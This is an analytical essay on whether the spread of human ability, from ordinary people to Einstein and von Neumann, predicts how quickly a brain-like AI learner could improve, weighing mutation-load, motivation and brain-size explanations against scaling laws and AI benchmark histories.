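Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* illustrates the idea with a scale of intelligence. In everyday life, people put a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky draws a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, with the last two very close together, and continues the line far to the right. Both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had perhaps a few "engine tweaks". When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a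 conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be much further to the right.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* depends on Yudkowsky being right about design and Hofstadter being right about achievement. In 1905, while working full-time in the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived *E* = *mc*². His brain didn't need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's, so the essay attributes his advantage to small changes in the brain's settings.

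*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives other examples of large gaps. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

A small gap in ability can produce a large gap in achievement. Suppose a discovery requires ten correct steps in a row, and one physicist gets each step right 50% of the time and another 60%. The second will complete the discovery about six times as often. A machine improved by the same amount would also make about six times as many discoveries, so a small improvement to its algorithm could matter a lot. But this doesn't show how hard it would be to raise a machine from 50% to 60%.

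The argument also depends on people having had much the same experience. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* points out that Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five. It proposes that people with equal background knowledge and motivation would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. Evidence from chess players suggests that learning speed varies more than that, perhaps threefold, but that is still tiny compared with the gap between Carlsen and a beginner.

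Human brains are also somewhat less alike than the scale implies. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The largest was about 40% bigger than the smallest, and an engineer would not consider that a minor change in the size of a network.

### John von Neumann

People usually cite the mathematician John von Neumann to show that a human brain can far outperform a typical one. Much of his reputation rests on testimony, including the story that he could recite whole books. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like his indicated a species superior to humans, and Edward Teller said he could never keep up with von Neumann.

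Bethe and Teller are better witnesses than most, because they were outstanding physicists who had worked with him. But people like to tell stories about a famous genius, and his fast mental arithmetic would have been more useful and impressive before fast computers existed. "Never could keep up" is also hard to quantify.

Von Neumann's published work is stronger evidence. He helped found game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis and described the design that most computers still follow. Opportunity and hard work contributed, but hardly anyone with the same opportunities would have matched what he did. His brain had the same basic design as everyone else's, so the room for improvement over a typical person must extend at least to his level.

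Engineers who could build one artificial von Neumann could run thousands of copies, perhaps much faster than the original, and that would matter a great deal even if no machine ever surpassed him. But they can't learn from his existence how to build the first one. By Hsu's estimate, he needed about 600 more helpful genetic variants than a typical person, and someone who knows such a combination exists still has to find it.

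### Broken machines

Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, gave the main objection to the argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car at home that can't yet reach two miles an hour might think it will soon be very fast, because the slow cars in the yard differ so little from the fast ones.

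But the slow cars are rocket cars with faults, such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing one might take an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast car, whereas turning the home-made car into a rocket car might take two centuries.

Harmful mutations could affect brains as the broken tank affects the car. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. The number that people carry depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm each does and how strongly selection acts against them. AI Impacts points out that none of this depends on how hard it is to design a better brain. We should expect people to differ widely whether improvement is easy or hard, so the spread is poor evidence either way.

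How strong the objection is depends on how much of the spread comes from damage. Smithsonian's *Is There a Gene That Makes People Stupid* describes a theory that humanity has one baseline intelligence and that people differ from it because of their mutations, but calls the theory speculative. DNA studies partly support it. High scorers seem to have fewer rare harmful variants than expected, but common variants also contribute to the spread, and these aren't necessarily harmful.

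Some mechanisms in the brain limit learning or memory, so a fault in one of them can sometimes improve how well a brain learns or remembers, even if it causes problems elsewhere. In mice, blocking the protein Rac1 improved memory, and losing the gene Tsc1 in some brain cells sped up learning.

Isolated talents are also hard to explain as the result of damage. Millidge (2025), in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*, observes that some people are good at many things but have a few glaring weaknesses, while others are mediocre at most things and extremely good at a few. Faults in a good design could easily cause the weaknesses, but it is less clear how they could cause the talents, unless they release abilities that the rest of the brain normally suppresses, as Snyder proposed for savants.

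Alexander accepts that damage could explain why people vary so much, but thinks we still need to explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein doesn't look trivial, when an average person is vastly more intelligent than a mouse. Perhaps the gap isn't trivial because humans are so far above other animals. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of animal intelligence, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200. Harmful mutations could then bring an average person down to 100 and a much less able one down to 50, and both would still be far above a chimpanzee.

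If so, a steadily improving machine would take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would have gone from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. Alexander compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. The scores are invented and Alexander is unsure of the theory. Still, his argument shows that someone could reject the inference from human variation and expect rapid improvement anyway, based on the gap between species.

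### Would repairing every defect be enough?

Even if damage explains most of the spread, repairing all of it might produce a learner far above almost everyone. *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2014) quotes Gregory Cochran, a physicist who turned to genetics. He thinks everyone has many hidden genetic flaws, which together have a large effect. The article suggests that removing them could be a shortcut to radically higher intelligence.

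How much repair could achieve depends on how many defects people have. Suppose every defect does equal harm and defects occur independently of one another:

| Defects in an average person | People with none | Defects in the best person alive | Lead of a person with none over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0 | 3.2 SDs |
| 25 | 1 in 72 billion | Probably 1 | 5 SDs |
| 100 | Effectively nobody | About 43 | 10 SDs |

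If people have ten defects on average, about 360,000 people alive today have none, and repairing every defect would raise a typical person only to their level. If the average is 100, even the best person alive has more than 40 defects, and repairing all of them would produce someone far more able than anyone in history.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* suggests that people with no "broken parts" would all learn at very similar rates, but that no such people exist. If none exist, people can't average ten defects each, but they could average 25 or 100. In every row of the table, a person with all defects repaired would be above almost everyone, so the reply is right about people.

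It is less clear that the reply works for machines. A reader suggested to Grace that computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace answered that the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to design. It would be strange for engineers to have a much better design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

This answer is less convincing for a brain-like learner than for AI in general. Engineers who copied the brain's learning principles would copy the design everyone shares, not one person's mutations, so they could leave out most human defects without having to find them.

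However, engineers would introduce faults of their own. The first network that Weijters and colleagues trained on calendar dates had a reasonable design but poor settings, and they could improve it quickly because they could easily check whether a change had helped. Whether engineers could do the same for a brain-like learner depends on how well they understand the brain's design and how quickly they can test it, and the spread of ability among people is little help in judging either.

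### Does a very high IQ bring proportionate achievement?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, disputed the other half of the argument in a 2017 essay. He argued that people with extremely high IQs don't live extraordinary lives, solve problems that others thought unsolvable or take over the world, as they would if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain.

Chollet thinks that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't by itself make the factory produce more.

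Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It opens by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. The long-term study of mathematically precocious children also counts against Chollet, because higher scorers achieved more even within the top 1%. But it is hard to say whether achievement is "proportionate" to IQ, since IQ scores only rank people.

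Yudkowsky mainly argues that people differ too little to show what a much better mind could do. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees might notice that the smartest ones don't build rockets and wrongly conclude that no brain could. Even von Neumann couldn't have worked out how to play Go by himself and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself.

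This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human achievement sets a limit for machines, but it also weakens the original argument. If people are too alike to show what lies far beyond them, Einstein's lead over other physicists can't show much about it either. Improving a brain-like algorithm may bring large gains at first and then little more.

One of Yudkowsky's examples does concern differences between people. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. So many less able minds can't always substitute for an exceptional one. But Kasparov had also practised far more than most of his opponents, so the game doesn't show how much of his advantage came from his brain.

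Chollet is surely right that a better learner still needs something to learn from. He expects that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve no more than a smart person if it had a human body and lived in the modern world. Yudkowsky replies that a learner can need some experience without needing so much that it is seriously slowed down. An AI could also read the internet and think a million times faster than a person, which no human genius has been able to do.

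### How long does AI take to cross the human range?

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, much longer than we would expect if the human range were as narrow as Yudkowsky's scale suggests. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that a program reached a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 and that a program first surpassed the highest human rating in 2006, 49 years later. Going from a rating of 1300 to 2800 took roughly forty of those years.

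Programs also took decades to cross the human range in other board games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30. But AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for identifying what is in a photograph took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

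AI caught up with professional forecasters even faster. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but only 1.25 in early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was down to 0.26 by the summer. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61% chance and a 50% chance, while a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

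The fall from 20 points looks a little more dramatic than it was, because the professionals had led by 11.3, 8.9 and 17.7 points in the three tournaments before that. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. But the last two leads were too small to distinguish from zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells these people's forecasts, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, partly because AI models had not matched these forecasters in a small sample of its client work.

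The Metaculus professionals are among the best forecasters in the world, so their tournaments cover only the top of the human range, whereas AI Impacts measured almost the whole range in chess. The two periods therefore don't show that AI now crosses the whole range forty times as fast, though progress at the top has clearly been rapid.

The time also depends on the method. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain length. If there are about 30 legal moves at each step, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing. With computing power doubling every two years, a 30-fold increase takes almost ten years. People examine far fewer moves but choose them much better. A program that chose moves in a more human way might have crossed the same range in much less time.

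Chess ratings also measure skill rather than the ability to learn. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to match the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo therefore reached the top of the human range in skill, but with about 2,000 times as much practice.

Human champions are far below the limit of what is possible in chess. By July 2020, the best program had a rating of 3558, compared with 2882 for the best human player ever. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is about a third of the human range from beginner to champion.

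None of these systems is brain-like, however. Chess programs search enormous numbers of positions, and many of the forecasting bots use language models to read the news. Their progress is evidence of how wide the human range is on particular tasks, but it doesn't show how far the brain's learning algorithm could improve.

### What could an engineer do with each explanation?

Knowing why people differ would strengthen the inference from people to machines. For example, AI Impacts says that if people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, scaling up a machine would probably bring large gains too. The motivation, settings and genetic-tail explanations also suggest different ways to improve a brain-like learner.

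If exceptional people differ from others mainly in motivation, an engineer should concentrate on a machine's rewards and practice. People can't simply decide to find calendars fascinating, but an engineer can make a program spend all its time on them. An engineer can also train two copies of a program on different skills at once, whereas someone who practises the violin for 10,000 hours can't use those hours for mathematics.

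The program would improve at what it practised without learning any more from each hour. AI developers already do much of this. Millidge notes that when a model does badly at a task, one of the developers' first responses is to add more examples of that task. So they have already made some of the improvement that the motivation explanation suggests is possible.

If unusual learning settings explain savants' abilities, changing a few of these settings in a machine could help it learn more from the same experience. An engineer could test ten learning rates in ten training runs, including rates that no human brain has had. Testing every combination of settings would be much harder, since five settings with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. Some changes would also improve memory but worsen generalisation. This explanation offers the best hope of a quick improvement, but nobody has measured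 a learning setting in a savant.

The genetic-tail explanation suggests that large gains require many adjustments at once. In the earlier model with 10,000 equally common variants, one more helpful copy raises ability by only about a seventieth of an SD. If training runs varied as much as people do, an engineer would need about 40,000 runs with a change of that size and 40,000 without it to be fairly confident that it helped. The engineer could greatly reduce that number by keeping almost everything else the same between runs. But even if each change were easy to test, reaching von Neumann's level would take hundreds of them.

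An engineer could have a shortcut, because many genetic variants can act through a single property. Thousands of variants affect a person's height, but a sculptor can make a statue taller by changing one measurement. Similarly, if most of the variants that raise intelligence do so by making the brain slightly larger, an engineer could get much the same effect by enlarging the network. But if each variant improves a different detail of how the brain works, the engineer would have to find and adjust those details one by one.

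## How large a change in a learning system would match the human range?

In 2022 Beren Millidge pointed out that differences in brain size can't easily explain the enormous differences in what people can do. Human brains are all roughly the same size, and artificial neural networks improve only slowly as they grow. If size were the main cause, an engineer could match more able people just by enlarging a network.

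*The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) reports that the brains of 1,130 adults weighed between 900 and 1,720 grams, so the heaviest was less than twice as heavy as the lightest. Neuron counts vary slightly more. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports that 94 Danish adults had between 14.7 and 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex.

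### How fast does error fall with size?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its error, or "loss", is high if it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say. The rest shrinks as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. A scaling law is a formula for how fast it shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that very large increases in computation often reduce the loss only modestly.

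Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that one part of the avoidable error depends on the model's size and another on the amount of training data. Each part is inversely proportional to the cube root of the quantity it depends on, so a model has to be eight times as large to halve the first part. Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data.

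| Size | Training data | Computation | Avoidable error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 79% |
| 8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 10% |

Suppose the brain followed the same law. Among the Danish adults studied, the one with the most neurons had 2.2 times as many as the one with the fewest. If both had the same experience and the same number of connections per neuron, the part of the error that depends on size would be 23% lower in the larger brain. If size and experience had contributed equally to the smaller brain's error, the total would be about 11% lower, which seems too small to explain the difference between an average student and Einstein.

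Nobody has measured a scaling law for the brain, and neuron counts don't explain the differences between species very well. Pittella cites a count of 7.4 billion cortical neurons in one chimpanzee and an average of 16.3 billion in one study of humans. That is a ratio of 2.2, the same as between the two Danes, but the Danes were surely far more alike mentally than a person and a chimpanzee are. The long-finned pilot whale has more neocortical neurons than humans do, according to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*.

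### Can a small drop in error make a large difference?

Millidge's puzzle would disappear if a small drop in error made many more tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for tasks in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that a system can complete with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *s* = 50%, raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138.

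An error rate 11% lower, as in the example of the two Danes, would raise the first figure only from 69 steps to about 78. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the system with the lower error rate would succeed about once in 7,600 attempts and the other about once in 23,000. So a small advantage makes little difference on tasks that both systems can usually complete but a large difference on very hard ones, as it did for the two imaginary physicists in the previous section.

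Sinha and colleagues also tested real language models. They gave each model a list of words with assigned numbers, then named words one at a time and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for longer. Even the best of these models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones. The formula assumes a constant error rate, so it can overstate how long a model will stay accurate.

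Tests could also exaggerate how much people differ. Imagine 1,000 mental tasks, of which everyone can do 900, such as recognising a friend's face, and nobody can do 60. An average person can do 20 of the remaining 40 and a very able person can do 36. Test designers have good reason to leave out questions that everyone or nobody can answer, so their test would use only the 40 tasks on which people differ. The two people would score 50% and 90%, although they can do 92% and 93.6% of all the tasks. But this can't fully explain the puzzle, since one of the tasks on which people differ is inventing new technology, which matters much more than most of the others.

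Alternatively, people may differ in settings other than size. Millidge suggested that harmful mutations might make signals in the brain noisier. The noise would hardly affect a quick task such as recognising a cup, but it could ruin a long chain of reasoning, for the reason Sinha and colleagues' formula illustrates.

Some evidence suggests that properties other than size matter. In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans from 38,824 people. People whose nerve fibres had a more orderly structure tended to do better on cognitive tests, and this property was almost unrelated to brain size. The association was weak, however, and stronger at older ages, so it may partly reflect how well people's brains had aged. At the level of individual cells, Miller and Sherwood (2019) discuss in *What single neurons can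 tell us* a study that found a correlation between IQ and the shape and activity of certain neurons in the temporal cortex. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* linked higher scores to larger and faster cells.

A language model can improve a lot at a task without getting larger. In Sinha and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn when it had to answer immediately, but R1, a version of it that reasons in writing first, could complete more than 100.

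### Converting the human range into network size

An estimate by tickybob asks how much larger a typical brain would have to be to match a world-historical genius if size were the only thing that varied. The calculation has four steps:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17% of the average.
2. Differences in brain volume, which stands in for neuron count, explain at least 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. For neuron count to produce the whole spread by itself, its SD would have to be 1/√0.05 = 4.47 times as large, or 76%.
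3. The most able of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SD above average. That person's "effective neuron count" would be 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six times the typical number.
4. A language model six times as large needs about six times as much data to make the best use of its size, so training it takes about 36 times as much computation.

By tickybob's estimate, that is slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years apart. According to Liu and Gore's law, using 36 times as much computation would cut avoidable error by 45%.

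The last step probably doesn't describe people, since a genius doesn't get six times as much experience as everyone else. A network six times as large trained on the same data would need only about six times the computation, and its avoidable error would fall by perhaps 22%. The figure of 36 applies to a developer who increases both size and data sixfold.

The answer also depends on the other assumptions:

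| Assumption changed | Size compared with a typical brain | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 36 times |
| Size explains 15% of the variance | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| Neuron count has an SD of 10% | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| Each SD multiplies size by 1.76 | 39 times | 1,600 times |
| Each SD multiplies size by 2.02 | 96 times | 9,200 times |

tickybob says that the conclusion isn't sensitive to how much variance size explains, and the second row supports this. It is much more sensitive to whether effects add or multiply. If each SD multiplies effective size by 1.76, someone 6.5 SD above average has 1.76^6.5, or about 39 times the typical size. The last row is a more consistent version of the same idea. It treats the original 17% as a multiplication by 1.17 and applies the factor of 4.47 to its logarithm, so each SD multiplies size by 1.17^4.47, or 2.02.

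The additive version can't be right for the whole population. If one SD is worth 76% of a typical brain, anyone more than 1.3 SD below average, or about 9% of people, would have an effective neuron count below zero. The multiplicative version avoids this problem, but that doesn't make 39 or 96 the right answer for the top of the range. IQ scores can't settle the question because they only rank people.

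### How closely is brain size related to test scores?

The 5% figure is close to the best current estimate. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume explains about 6% of the variance in IQ. The first study to use brain scans found a correlation of 0.51, and estimates have tended to fall since. Selective publication seems to have slightly inflated even the 0.24 figure.

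Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, and Buchanan and colleagues put it at about 0.3. According to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, studies with better intelligence tests have found correlations of up to 0.39, which corresponds to 15% of the variance. Pietschnig and colleagues' most extreme analyses gave 0.10 and 0.37. Tickybob's additive method would give a brain 12 times the typical size for a correlation of 0.10 and 4 times for 0.37.

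Even a precise correlation wouldn't make the extrapolation safe. A brain with six times the usual number of neurons would be 29 SD above average in size, while nearly all the people in these studies were within 3 SD of average, so the relationship might not hold that far out. Extrapolating from ordinary genetic variation to a genome with every helpful variant has a similar problem.

The relationship between head size and intelligence already seems to weaken within the human range. *Head circumference and intelligence, schooling, employment, and income*, a review of 115 studies, found that a larger head in early childhood goes with higher intelligence mainly among children with small heads. The link is weak or absent from about 1 to 1.5 standard deviations above average, and above the 98th percentile a larger head seems to go with lower intelligence. But few studies looked at very large heads,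 and the largest of these, which covered 144,273 Swedish men, did not adjust for other differences between the men.

Very large heads are often a sign of illness. Accogli, Geraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Approach to Macrocephaly in Children*, say that children whose head circumference is more than 3 SD above average typically have genetic disorders that involve intellectual disability and autism. Some of these disorders make the brain grow too much, and in other children the extra volume is fluid. These cases are not good evidence about what would happen if an engineer enlarged a healthy design, and they make the answer hard to learn from people.

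Comparing men and women gives another reason for caution. Walløe and colleagues estimated that men average about 23 billion neocortical neurons and women 19 billion, a difference of about 1.1 SD if one SD is 17%. If more neurons raised test scores as much as the estimate assumes, men would score about 4 IQ points higher on average, but there is little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain compensate for the difference in brain size, in which case adding neurons is only one of several ways to get the same result.

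The estimate is therefore best taken as a conversion of units, like expressing a car's better aerodynamics as extra horsepower. The real geniuses had brains of ordinary size, not six times larger, so most of their advantage must have come from something other than size.

### How sensitive are artificial networks to their settings?

The obvious candidate is a setting such as the learning rate. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports the loss of a small language model, with 85 million connections outside its vocabulary tables, at five learning rates. The table below lists these losses, with a rough estimate of the extra computation needed to make up for each poor choice. The estimate assumes that 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable and that Liu and Gore's law applies to such a small model.

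| Learning rate compared with the best one tested | Loss | Computation needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 3.156 | 1.06 times |
| The best | 3.141 | None extra |
| Half | 3.179 | 1.2 times |
| One eighth | 3.484 | 3.6 times |
| One sixteenth | 3.779 | 9 times |

A learning rate that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm, but one that is far too low does a lot. Much of that harm comes from the model not finishing its learning. In Liu and Gore's account, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so using a sixteenth of the best rate is a bit like stopping after a sixteenth of the training. Rates that are too high can be even worse. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that when a term meant to stabilise training was too weak, the loss at high learning rates grew out of control in models of every size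 tested.

The learning rate is also one of the two most important settings to tune, along with the limit on how large a single correction can be, according to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). By contrast, a network's shape matters little. Liu and Gore calculate that the ratio of its width (the size of each layer) to its depth (the number of layers) can range from about 20 to 180 without raising the avoidable error by more than 5%.

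If brains respond similarly to their settings, one slightly unusual setting can't explain a genius. Suppose a typical person's learning rate is half the ideal and a genius has exactly the right one. By the figures above, the genius's advantage would be equivalent to about 1.2 times the computation, whereas the estimated gap is 36 times. Explaining the whole gap would take about 23 such settings, each at half its ideal value in a typical person and exactly right in the genius. That would fit a trait influenced by thousands of genes. But brains may be more sensitive to their settings than language models are, because a person who learns slightly faster may choose to practise more, which a language model can't do.

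Small disturbances can also change what a network gets right without changing how good it is overall. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered a model's connections by about one part in 100,000 at a sensitive moment in training. After 200 more steps, its top prediction was different in 35.7% of cases and 16.2% of its answers on standard tests were different, but its overall loss had barely changed. Two people with the same settings might also end up good at different questions by chance, though a savant's talent is a much larger difference than a few changed answers.

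### Do well-tuned systems have much left to gain?

Once engineers have found a good learning rate, adjusting it further barely helps. They can also do much of the tuning on small models, which takes less computation. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the best settings for AdamW, a standard training method, were the same for models with 124 million and 210 million connections. Some other methods needed a new learning rate for the larger model.

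Changes to the design are more promising, even if they don't alter how fast error falls with size. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports that most proposed improvements to models and training methods shift the error without changing the exponent in the scaling law. Liu and Gore similarly hypothesize that the exponents are fixed for current language models and that better designs reduce the coefficient. Their hypothesis fits data from several families of models, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the exponents can differ from one range of sizes to another.

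But a fixed power makes improvements in design more valuable than they may sound. Avoidable error falls only with the sixth root of computation, so a design that cuts it by 10% has the same effect as using 1.9 times the computation. Six such improvements in a row would be equivalent to using about 44 times the computation, which is more than tickybob's estimate of the gap between a typical person and the greatest genius.

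A new brain-like learning algorithm would probably start much less well tuned than today's language models, so the first improvements to it could be large and easy.

### What no human outlier can reveal

Even the most exceptional people have had human-sized brains and one lifetime to learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, while developers train language models on trillions. If brain-like learners followed Liu and Gore's law, one with 1,000 times as many connections and 1,000 times as much experience as a person would have a tenth of the avoidable error. No study of prodigies could confirm or refute that, because no person has had that many connections or that much experience.

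Experience could be the harder of the two to increase, since there may not be 1,000 lifetimes' worth of useful new material on a subject. Liu and Gore suggest that once the data are varied enough, the number of training steps matters more than the amount of new data, so going over the same material again might help. A person can reread a book too, but only within one lifetime.

A machine could also run faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. The gain would be much smaller for work that involves waiting. If a research project takes nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, speeding up the thinking alone can't make the project more than four times as fast.

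Humans have no equivalent to the exact copying of a trained network. Even an identical twin of von Neumann would have had to learn mathematics from the beginning, whereas a copied network starts with everything the original has learned. Engineers can also copy a half-trained network, change one setting and see which version does better. If the same experiment were possible with people, it would settle many of the arguments about savants.

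Many copies of one learner don't necessarily match a better learner. Sinha and colleagues found that combining several answers from the same model did not improve results as much as using a larger model. A thousand copies of a mathematician could work on a thousand problems at once, but they might all get stuck at the same point in the hardest one.
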